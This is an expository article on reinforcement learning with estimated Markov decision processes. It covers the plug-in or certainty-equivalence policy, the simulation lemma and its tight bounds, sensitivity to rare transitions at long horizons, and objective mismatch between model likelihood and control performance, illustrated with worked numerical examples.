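# Optimal policies from estimated Markov decision processes: when an accurate model is enough, and what fails with sparse data

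## Markov decision processes and models estimated from data

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of a problem in which someone acts repeatedly and the result of each action is partly random. It is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions from experience. A doctor who adjusts a treatment as the patient's condition changes faces such a problem, as does a trader who rebalances a portfolio. Neither knows the probabilities of the possible results. A natural approach is to estimate these probabilities from data, compute the best course of action under the estimates, and follow it in the real world.

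A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition probability P(s′ | s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities and rewards together form the model. A state-action pair is a state together with one of its available actions.

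A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value from a given state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for slightly less than half as much as the same reward now. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how many future steps matter. It equals 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as theorists usually assume, no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ).

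With finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is best from every starting state at once. Its value, V⋆, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V⋆(s′) ], where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The optimal value V⋆ of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. Given V⋆ and the model, we can find the best policy by choosing the action that maximises this sum in each state.

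### A machine that wears out

Suppose a machine has two states, good and worn, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A good machine can only be run, which earns 1 per step and leaves it good with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. A worn machine can be run or repaired. Running it earns 0.5 and leaves it worn. Repairing it earns nothing that step and returns it to good with probability 0.6.

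Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess of zero for the values of both states, puts that guess into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the new guess.

| Sweep | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Better action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | run |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.95 | 0.72 | run |
| 3 | 2.47 | 1.36 | 1.32 | run |
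| 4 | 3.03 | 1.72 | 1.82 | repair |
| 5 | 3.51 | 2.14 | 2.29 | repair |
| limit | 7.80 | 6.43 | 6.59 | repair |

After k sweeps, the values are the best achievable rewards over k steps. Repairing is worthwhile whenever at least four steps remain, but not when fewer remain.

The procedure converges because each sweep brings any two guesses closer together. If they differ by at most d in every state, averaging over next states and taking the best action cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* to derive a bound on the number of sweeps that grows with the effective horizon but does not depend on the number of states. For the machine, 67 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 0.01. Planning in a known MDP of modest size is therefore routine, and getting the model is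 the hard part.

### From counts to a policy

Suppose the owner does not know the probabilities but has a log of transitions. The obvious estimate is a frequency:

P̂(s′ | s,a) = (number of transitions from (s,a) to s′) ÷ (number of visits to (s,a)).

If the log contains 50 steps in which the machine was run in the good state, and it stayed good after 40 of them, the estimated probability that it stays good is 0.8. If three of four repairs worked, the estimated probability that a repair works is 0.75. These frequencies are the maximum likelihood estimates of the transition probabilities, meaning that they make the observed transitions as probable as possible. Much of the theory assumes that the decision-maker knows the rewards. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* fit unknown rewards by least squares, which in a finite MDP amounts to averaging the rewards observed at each state-action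 pair.

The MDP with these estimated probabilities is called the empirical MDP. The plug-in policy is the policy that is optimal in the empirical MDP, used as if that MDP were the true one. The name matches how *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes algorithms that estimate a model and then "plug in" the estimate to the Bellman recursion. An advantage of this approach is that the owner can reuse the model to plan again if the price of a repair changes, without collecting new data.

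The planning step uses only the fractions. Three successful repairs out of four and 300 out of 400 produce the same empirical MDP and the same plug-in policy, although the smaller count is far weaker evidence. A state-action pair with no visits has no estimate, since the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to choose one by convention.

### Where "certainty equivalence" comes from

The plug-in approach is also called certainty equivalence. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, explain that the learner computes the behaviour it would choose if it were certain that the estimate was true. The phrase is older than this use and originally referred to an exact theorem.

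The certainty equivalence theorem comes from economics. Herbert Simon published a version in 1956 and coined the term. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that, under certain conditions, the best first-period action for a planner facing several periods of uncertainty is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. Economists use the result when the objective is quadratic and the transition laws are linear (Hansen and Sargent, *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*).

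The control-theory notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give a one-line derivation for the one-period case. Let the cost of action a be (a − W)², where W is random with mean w. The expected cost is then (a − w)² plus the variance of W. The variance does not depend on a, so the action that minimizes the cost with W replaced by its mean also minimizes the expected cost under the full distribution.

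The same thing happens over many periods. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes a numerical check on a one-dimensional system with random shocks. As the standard deviation of the shocks rises from 0 to 3, the optimal decision rule does not change, and only the value of the problem gets worse.

This no longer holds when the cost function changes. In an example from the control notes, the cost is the distance between a and W, and the action a must be either −1 or +1. Suppose W is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, equally far from both actions, so a planner who considers only the mean may choose +1. The expected cost of that choice is 2.96, while the expected cost of choosing −1 is 1. The notes prove that for costs of this kind, acting on the mean gives an expected cost of at most three times the optimum, and the example comes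 close to that limit.

A more basic obstacle for MDPs is that their states are usually labels, such as "good" and "worn", which have no mean that could serve as the next state. Even with numerical states, replacing random quantities with their means can produce different deterministic problems depending on how the system is described, as van de Water and Willems (1981) point out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. For example, a quantity that is 0 or 4 with equal probability has a mean of 2. If the same quantity is written as the square of a variable that is 0 or 2, replacing that variable with its mean of 1 gives 1 instead.

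The modern usage avoids this by replacing the unknown transition probabilities with estimates. The plug-in policy takes full account of the randomness in the transitions, since its computation averages over next states in every sweep, but it ignores uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Simon's and Theil's theorem doesn't justify ignoring this uncertainty, even in linear-quadratic problems. For the linear-quadratic problem with estimated coefficients, Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, find an extra loss proportional to the square of the estimation error once that error is small. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore reduces the extra loss to roughly a hundredth, but not to zero.

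In the machine example, uncertainty about a probability can change the best decision. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that repairs never work and that they work with probability 0.7, and must commit to always running or always repairing a worn machine. Plugging in the mean success probability of 0.35 gives always-repair a value of 5.29 in the worn state, against 5.00 for always-run, so the owner repairs. But always-repair is worth 0 if repairs never work and 6.92 if they work with probability 0.7, so its expected value is only 3.46, and the owner should have left the machine running. Value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, because the same probability applies again at every later step, so the value at the average probability generally differs from the average value. The plug-in policy is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal, but its loss is guaranteed to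 be small when the estimate is accurate for every state-action pair.

### Three ways of getting the data

How accurate the estimate can be, and where, depends heavily on who chooses the state-action pairs that appear in the data.

Under generative sampling, the learner can request a transition from any state-action pair, as often as it likes. A simulator makes this possible, and engineers have built simulators for driving, robotics and games. The learner can draw the same number of transitions, N, from each pair, so that every frequency in the empirical MDP is computed from N observations. The owner of the machine could simulate a thousand repairs without waiting for anything to wear out. Chen and colleagues describe the setting as an idealisation that removes the problem of exploration and isolates the statistical one. In practice, estimates from a simulator describe the simulator, including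 its errors.

A learner that explores has to act in the environment it is studying. It can observe a repair only when the machine is worn, and each repair it tries to gain information reduces its reward by half a unit. But it can change its policy based on what it has observed, for example by returning to a state-action pair that has a low count.

With fixed records, the analyst cannot collect more data. The records come from decisions that somebody else has already made, under a behaviour policy that the analyst may not know. Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning. Hospital records are a typical case. If doctors rarely gave a certain drug to patients in a certain condition, the count for that state-action pair is low and will stay low. The important property of such records is their coverage, meaning how well they represent the state-action pairs that a given policy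 would visit. A large data set can still have poor coverage of the policy the analyst wants to assess.

A result from one of these settings therefore may not hold in another. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies a variant of the problem that penalises departures from a reference policy. It reports that the plug-in estimate matches the theoretical optimum under generative sampling, and constructs a case with many rarely tried actions in which the estimate fails on fixed records.

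### The value that counts

V(π) is the value of a policy π in the true MDP, and V̂(π) is its value in the empirical MDP. The plug-in policy, π̂, maximises V̂. The expected result of following it is V(π̂), not the V̂(π̂) that the decision-maker can compute from the data. The policy loss is V(π⋆) − V(π̂), where π⋆ is the optimal policy in the true MDP. Because the data are random, any guarantee on this loss must be probabilistic. The usual one, which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also adopt, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most ε from every starting state. The question is when the plug-in policy meets this standard, and how much data, and of what kind, it needs.

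An error in the predicted value and a policy loss can each occur without the other. In the machine example, the true probability that a repair works is 0.6. If the log contains four repairs, all successful, and the estimates for running the machine are exact, then repairs always work in the empirical MDP, and the predicted value of a worn machine is 7.63. The true value under the same policy is 6.59, so the prediction is about 1 too high. The policy loss is still zero, because the policy is to repair the worn machine, which is the correct action.

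If only one of the four repairs succeeds, the estimated success probability is 0.25 and the plug-in policy is never to repair. The policy's predicted and true values in the worn state are both 5.00, so an owner who later compared the machine's earnings with the forecast would find no discrepancy. Yet the policy loss is 1.59, about a quarter of the optimal value. The chance of seeing at most one success in four repairs is about 18 percent.

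## Why planning in an accurate model gives a near-optimal policy

The argument that an accurate model leads to a small policy loss has four premises:

1. The environment is an MDP in the states that the decision-maker uses.
2. For every state-action pair, the estimated reward and transition probabilities are close to the true ones.
3. If two models are close in this sense, every policy has nearly the same value in both.
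4. The planner finds the optimal policy of the estimated model.

The premise that close models give close values is a theorem, known as the simulation lemma. The others can fail in a particular application.

If the environment is not an MDP, there are no true transition probabilities to estimate. Suppose the owner's log records both lightly worn and badly worn machines as "worn", and repairs work with probability 0.9 on lightly worn machines and 0.3 on badly worn ones. The success rate in the log then depends on which machines the owner repaired. Repairing sooner would change the mix of machines repaired, and so the success rate, so even a million logged repairs might not give the right number for the new policy. Kearns and Singh (2002), who introduced the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, list the assumption that the learner can observe the state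 as a caveat and accept that it may be impractical for some problems.

The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* name two conditions for an estimated model to have a small statistical error: the class of candidate models must contain a good approximation of the true MDP, and the data must cover the state-action space. A table of frequencies can represent any finite MDP, so with such a table only the coverage condition can fail.

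### From value error to policy loss

Let ε be the largest difference between a policy's true value and its value in the estimated model, over all policies and starting states. This compares one policy in two MDPs, whereas the policy loss compares two policies in one MDP. We can connect them by adding and subtracting the estimated values of both policies:

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

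The first bracket, the amount by which the model undervalues the truly optimal policy, is at most ε. The middle bracket is at most zero because the plug-in policy is optimal in the estimated model. The last bracket, the amount by which the model overvalues the plug-in policy, is also at most ε. The loss is therefore at most 2ε.

In the example where the machine's log contains one successful repair out of four, the optimal policy of repairing has a true value of 6.59 in the worn state but an estimated value of 4.46, so the first bracket is 2.13. The plug-in policy never repairs and is worth 5.00 in both the true and estimated models, so the last bracket is zero. The middle bracket is 4.46 − 5.00 = −0.54. The three brackets sum to 1.59, the policy loss found earlier, which is well below the bound of 4.26.

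The factor of two allows for the model to undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Suppose the best policy is worth 51 and another policy is worth 49, but the model undervalues the first by 1 and overvalues the second by 1. Both then appear to be worth 50, so the planner may pick the worse policy and lose 2.

Stopping planning early adds a term to the bound on the loss. If the resulting policy's estimated value is within η of the best estimated value, the middle bracket is at most η and the loss is at most 2ε + η. *Certainty Equivalence* uses its title as the name for separating estimation error from planning error in this way. Value iteration can make η as small as we like in a finite MDP, so we only need to control ε.

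### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds ε in terms of the model's errors. Each state-action pair has a row of transition probabilities, one for each possible next state. The L1 error of a row is the sum of the absolute differences between its estimated and true probabilities. If a repair works with probability 0.6 and the estimate is 0.605, the estimated probability of failure is also off by 0.005, so the L1 error is 0.01. Half the L1 error is the amount of probability that the estimate puts on the wrong next states.

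Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward and ε_T the largest L1 error in any row, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Fix a policy, and let V(s) and V̂(s) be its true and estimated values from state s. Write r(s) and P(s′ | s) for the reward and transition probabilities of the action it takes in s. The value of a fixed policy satisfies a Bellman equation without the maximum, V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′), and V̂ satisfies the same equation with the estimates r̂ and P̂. Subtracting one from the other gives

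V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] · V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The reward term is at most ε_R in size. In the next term, the differences P − P̂ sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) changes nothing. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range leaves numbers of size at most 1/(2(1−γ)), so the term is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The last term is γ times an average of value differences, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest value difference in any state. Together these give D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

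D ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The same bound holds for every policy, so it holds for ε. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in this form as a standard result.

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) enters the transition term twice. A wrong next state can reduce the return by up to a whole horizon's worth of reward, and such an error can occur at every step of the horizon. With exact rewards, γ = 0.9 and an L1 error of 0.01, the value error is at most 0.45 out of a maximum value of 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same L1 error, the bound is 49.5 out of 100. The bound on policy loss is twice that, or 99, which is almost no guarantee because no policy can lose more than 100.

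The constants vary between sources. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun does not subtract the midpoint, so its bound on the value error is twice as large, 99 in this example. It states that if every row has an L1 error of at most (1−γ)²ε, then every policy's value is accurate to within ε and the plug-in policy is within 2ε of the optimum. For a value error of at most 1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, this condition requires an L1 error of at most 0.0001 in each row.

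Kearns and Singh originally proved the lemma differently. They assume that each transition probability is within α of the truth, and follow whole paths of T steps, where T is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor. An error of α is relatively larger for a rare transition than for a common one, so they set aside every path that crosses a transition with probability below √α and show that such paths contribute little to the value. On the other paths, each probability has a relative error of at most √α, and if α is small enough the product of T such errors stays close to 1. This proof requires α to shrink with the square of the tolerated value error, whereas under the L1 condition, which came into use in 2003, the permitted model error shrinks only in proportion to the tolerated value error.

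### Where model errors count

The lemma takes the worst row in the whole model, but a policy's value depends only on the rows that it uses. *Certainty Equivalence* makes this precise with an exact formula:

V̂(π) − V(π) = Σ d̂(s,a) · [ r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ · Σ (P̂(s′ | s,a) − P(s′ | s,a)) · V(s′) ]

Here d̂(s,a) is the expected number of times that π visits the pair in the estimated model, with later visits discounted, and V(s′) is the true value of π from the next state. An error at a pair that the policy never visits has no effect, which is why a bad estimate of the repair probability left the value of the never-repair policy exactly right. An error that moves probability between next states of equal value also has no effect.

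*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) applies the same idea to the policy loss, which it bounds by a weighted sum of reward and transition errors. The weights depend on how often state-action pairs occur, so an error at a rarely visited pair adds little. These weights are hard to determine in advance because the decomposition involves the optimal policy, which is unknown, and the plug-in policy, which depends on the estimation errors. Requiring accuracy in every row avoids having to predict where either policy will go.

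### A tight bound

The recursive proof counts some errors more than once. At each step, it allows for another ε_T/2 of the total probability to go to the wrong states, without excluding probability that already went there at earlier steps. With an L1 error of ε_T = 0.01, the total reaches 1 after 200 steps and 2 after 400, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the part that is still right. They define the overlap of two probability distributions as the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The true and estimated models start in the same state, with an overlap of 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which in the example is still 37 percent after 200 steps. In the worst case, the part of the true distribution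 outside the overlap earns a reward of 1 per step and the corresponding part of the estimated distribution earns nothing. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

At γ = 0.99, with exact rewards and an L1 error of 0.01, this bound is 100 − 66.9, or about 33.1, compared with 49.5 for the older bound.

Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound can hold under the same conditions. In the true MDP of their example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and the agent never leaves either state. In the estimated MDP, the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability ε_T/2 per step. This acts like extra discounting, so the policy's value falls from 100 in the true MDP to 66.9 in the estimated one, as if γ were 0.985. The difference between the two values equals the bound.

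The following table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, where the maximum value is 100.

| L1 error of each row | Value error, standard bound | Value error, tight bound | Policy loss, twice the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 166 |

The two bounds nearly coincide for small errors because the standard bound is the linear approximation of the tight one at zero error. The tight bound is noticeably better only when the errors are already too large for a useful guarantee. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 at this horizon still requires an L1 error of about 0.0001. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, progress must come from changing what the model is trained to get right rather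 than from a sharper analysis of the same error.

The same method works for undiscounted problems that end after a fixed number of steps H. With exact rewards, the standard bound is then ε_T · H(H−1)/4. For 100 steps and an L1 error of 0.01, this bound is 24.8 and the tight version is 21.2.

Lobel and Parr prove tightness only for the value error. For the policy loss they double the bound, which gives about 66 in the main example, but they don't show that a loss this large can occur. The following example shows that it can. Suppose the decision-maker chooses between actions A and B at every step. Either action leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.995. With probability 0.005, A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The estimated model swaps these two destinations, so each action's transition row has an L1 error of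 0.01. While the state is unchanged, A gives a reward of 0.494 per step and B gives none. In the estimated model A is worth 33.0 and B 33.1, so the planner picks B. A is actually worth 66.2 and B is worth 0, so the policy loss is 66.2.

This example requires an estimate that replaces the best possible outcome with the worst for one action and does the reverse for the other. Ordinary sampling error can be far less harmful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. Of the four state-action pairs, only keeping a low-mileage engine leads to a random next state. With 25 samples per pair, the error in the optimal value averaged 0.50 over 200 runs, and the simulation lemma's bound averaged 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the figures were 0.036 and 1.02. The error and the bound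 shrank at the same rate, with the bound about 28 times the error in both cases. The plug-in policy was exactly optimal in every run. A problem with two states and one uncertain probability is about as easy as such problems get, so the ratio of 28 has no general significance, but the simulation shows that the bound can be large even when the plug-in policy loses nothing.

### Optimal and near-optimal

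In a finite MDP, the bound 2ε can sometimes guarantee an optimal policy, not just a near-optimal one. There are finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Each one that is not optimal has a positive largest loss over the starting states, and we call the smallest of these losses the gap. If the planner returns a deterministic policy and 2ε is below the gap, the policy must be optimal, because every non-optimal deterministic policy has a largest loss of at least the gap.

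The machine has two deterministic policies, and the gap between them is 1.59, the value the owner loses by never repairing. By the tight bound, an L1 error below 0.019 in every row guarantees the optimal policy. To meet this condition, the owner must know the probability that a repair works to within about 0.01. The condition is much stricter than necessary. If the true probability is 0.6 and the other rows are exact, any estimate above 0.311 leads to the right decision, so the estimate can be 0.28 too low.

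*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses this step from near-optimal to optimal in an algorithm for maximizing the probability of ever reaching a target state. At each stage, the algorithm halves both its tolerated loss and its tolerated probability of failure. Once the tolerated loss is below the gap, every successful stage yields an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy is optimal. That stage is unknown during learning, because it depends on the gap and on other properties of the unknown MDP.

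When the value error is known to be at most ε, a plug-in policy that beats another policy by more than 2ε in the estimated model also beats it in the true model. If the lead is smaller, the other policy may be better in the true model, but by at most 2ε. For example, if two treatments differ in value by 0.01, a tiny estimation error can make the plug-in policy recommend the worse one, and the patient then loses 0.01.

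The chosen action can therefore change abruptly while the value barely changes. Two analysts with equally good data may obtain policies that disagree in many states, and both may be near-optimal. The guarantee covers the reward a policy earns, so it does not show that each recommended action is the best one in its state.

### A small leak and a long horizon

The effective horizon enters the bound twice, so an error too small to notice can dominate the result when the horizon is long enough. Suppose a safe action pays 0.9 per step forever, while a risky action pays 1 per step but leads with probability 0.0001 to a state that pays nothing and can't be left. A plant owner deciding whether to skip maintenance faces this kind of choice.

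The probability that the leak never occurs in a thousand samples of the risky action is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. In that case, the estimated leak probability is zero, the L1 error of that action's transition row is 0.0002, and the plug-in policy takes the risky action. Whether this is a mistake depends on the discount factor.

| Objective | Always risky | Always safe | Loss if the sample misses the leak |
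|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 99.0 | 90 | 0 |
| γ = 0.999 | 909 | 900 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At γ = 0.99 the risky action is better. The model estimates its value as 100 instead of 99.0, which doesn't affect the choice. A single leak in the sample would raise the estimated leak probability to 0.001, ten times the true value, but the planner would still choose the risky action, with an estimated value of 91.0 against 90 for the safe one. Only a sample with two or more leaks would lead to the wrong choice, and the probability of that is about 0.5 percent. At γ = 0.9999 the safe action is better, and a sample of a thousand leads to the wrong choice about 90 percent of the time. The best action changes from risky to safe at an effective horizon of about 1,100 steps.

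The risky action earns a long-run average reward of 1 if the leak has probability zero and 0 if it has any positive probability, however small, because the leak eventually occurs. For any number of samples, there is a leak probability small enough that the learner misses the leak 90 percent of the time, and missing it always reduces the average reward by 0.9 per step. With a fixed discount factor, a leak that is harder to detect also does less damage, which is why the argument from accurate models works.

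*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) makes the same distinction for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as reaching a target while always avoiding certain states. Like average reward, these goals are sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, but discounting them removes this sensitivity. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general condition. A limited number of samples is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability if the objective is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that two histories with a long enough common beginning must have nearly equal scores. Discounted reward meets this condition because it gives little weight to what happens after the common beginning, whereas average reward fails it because it depends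 entirely on what happens in the long run.

Extra knowledge can restore a guarantee for some of the sensitive objectives. Palasamudram and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for the probability of reaching a target when the transition probabilities are completely unknown, but that one is possible if the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the leak example, if the owner knew that every possible transition had a probability of at least 0.01, a thousand samples without a leak would be almost conclusive evidence that no leak was possible. A leak with probability 0.01 would be missed only about 4 times in 100,000. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the sensitivity by evaluating each policy under the worst transition probabilities near the estimated ones.

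Kearns and Singh prove a simulation lemma for average reward, but it covers only policies whose average reward over T steps is close to their long-run average, and it requires a more accurate model as T grows. The risky action needs about 100,000 steps before its expected average reward falls to 0.1. For T that large, the permitted error in each probability is many orders of magnitude below 0.0001, so a model that misses the leak does not satisfy the lemma's condition.

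Choosing a smaller γ makes the bound easier to satisfy, but it also changes the problem. The risky action is optimal at γ = 0.99 because a disaster that takes 10,000 steps on average has almost no weight in the discounted sum. An owner who needs the plant to last for decades could follow a policy with zero loss by this measure and still almost certainly lose the plant.

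## Kinds of accuracy that do not protect the policy

The simulation lemma guarantees a small policy loss when the estimated model is accurate at every state-action pair. Analysts usually can't check this condition, because they don't know the true probabilities. They rely instead on a score, such as the average prediction error on held-out records, but the policy can be very bad even when that score is very good.

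Four kinds of accuracy are easy to confuse:

- Uniform accuracy means that the L1 error is small in every transition row.
- Average accuracy means that the L1 error is small on average, with each row weighted by its share of the data.
- Value accuracy means that the model gives every policy close to its true value, whatever else it gets wrong.
- Causal accuracy means that the estimated probabilities describe what happens when the decision-maker takes an action, which can differ from what happened in the records when someone else took it.

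The lemma assumes uniform accuracy with respect to the true environment. Value accuracy is also enough, because the 2ε bound on the policy loss depends only on it. Average accuracy is not enough, and no score computed from the records can detect a lack of causal accuracy.

### An average over the data

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a rarely tried action gives none. Both leave the state unchanged, but in the estimated model the rare action leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step forever. The estimated transition row for the rare action has an L1 error of 2, the largest possible. If this state-action pair makes up 0.1 percent of the data and every other row is exact, the average L1 error over the data is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002.

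With γ = 0.9, the estimated value of the rare action is 9, against 5 for always playing safe, so the plug-in policy takes the rare action. In the true environment the action has no effect, so the policy repeats it at every step and earns 0 instead of 5. The average L1 error along the policy's path is 2.

A table of frequencies can have an error this large only when the data set is small. In 1,000 records the pair occurs about once, so one misrecorded transition determines the whole row. A neural network can make a similar error with far more data, because its parameters affect many pairs and training may fit a rare pair less well in order to fit others better.

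Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data, and take the largest ratio. Their bound on the policy loss, which they show is tight, multiplies the average L1 error by the mean of two such ratios, one for the plug-in policy and one for the policy it competes with. The ratio for the policy in the example is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and multiplying it by the average error of 0.002 again gives 2. To guarantee an L1 error of 0.0001 at the pair in the example from the average alone, the analyst would need an average error of 0.0000001.

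The competing policy's ratio is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The plug-in policy's ratio is more awkward because the analyst learns it only after planning. Ross and Bagnell remove it from the guarantee by alternating between planning and data collection. They collect half of each new batch by running the current policy, then refit the model to all the data collected so far. An analyst with fixed records can't use this method because it requires new data.

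### Objective mismatch

Most training procedures maximise the likelihood of the observed transitions, which is also an average over the data. Ross and Bagnell show that if the model's average log-likelihood per transition is k below the true model's, the average L1 error is at most √(2k). A shortfall of 0.000002 therefore guarantees an average error of at most 0.002, but the analyst doesn't know the true model's likelihood and so can't calculate the shortfall.

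Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the gap between what training optimises and what the controller needs. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend for likelihood on data spread over the whole state space. In some cartpole experiments, the controller's reward and the model's likelihood on held-out data peaked at very different points in training.

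In one experiment, researchers started with a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, because a model with a high average likelihood can still be wrong in a few places that matter to the controller. Finding these errors took a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that such models exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

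Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to transitions near an expert's path, and the controller then learned cartpole from less data. But the method needs the expert's path in advance, which is close to already having a solution to the task.

The same gap has reappeared with models that predict the future as video. *Dream.exe* (2026) tests whether a robot can carry out the manipulation shown in a generated video. The videos' physical plausibility had a correlation of −0.03 with task success. Veo 3.1 scored highest on how well its videos followed the task but succeeded in only 3.3 percent of trials at the first level, while the visually weaker SeedDance 2.0 succeeded in 15.1 percent. In *World-in-World* (2025), which scores models by whether an agent that uses them completes its task, visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and controllability mattered more. A planner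 has to compare actions, so it needs predictions that change correctly when the action changes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) criticizes much of this recent literature for rederiving objective mismatch without connecting it to the earlier answers.

### Errors that do no harm

A model can also be badly wrong and still give the right policy. As the previous section explained, an error does not change the policy if it only moves probability between next states of equal value.

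Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if, for every policy and every function in them, both models give the same result for

r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · v(s′)

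in every state, where r and P are the rewards and transition probabilities under the policy. Larger sets leave fewer equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left.

The definition matters most when the analyst's class of models is too simple to include the true model. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can then miss a model that is exactly right for the policies and functions of interest, because it trades off accuracy across all possible uses. In experiments on a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and cartpole, they restricted the models' complexity and compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence. Training for value equivalence generally gave better policies, and on the first two tasks its advantage was especially large for the most restricted models.

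Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, weaken the requirement so that the model only has to give every deterministic policy its true value. Many models can satisfy this, since irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, can behave in any way. A policy that is optimal in any one of these models is also optimal in the true environment. This guarantee is lost if the requirement leaves out even one policy. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it so that the planner chooses a suboptimal one.

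Value accuracy also depends on the rewards. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.8 and state Y with probability 0.2, but the model swaps these probabilities. The error doesn't affect the expected value of the next state while X and Y are both worth 5. If a price change makes X worth 6 and Y worth 4, the true expected value is 5.6, but the model gives 4.4. Reusing the model after such a change requires accurate transition probabilities.

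### Training a model for its decisions

The best-known system of this type is MuZero, a game-playing algorithm from DeepMind. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and action choices with targets, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the transition probabilities have no target of their own. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports tests in which the model generalised poorly to policies it had not seen, as the theory predicts. This limited how far planning could improve on the current policy. MuZero still works partly because its search favours actions that are already likely under the current policy, and the model is more accurate for those.

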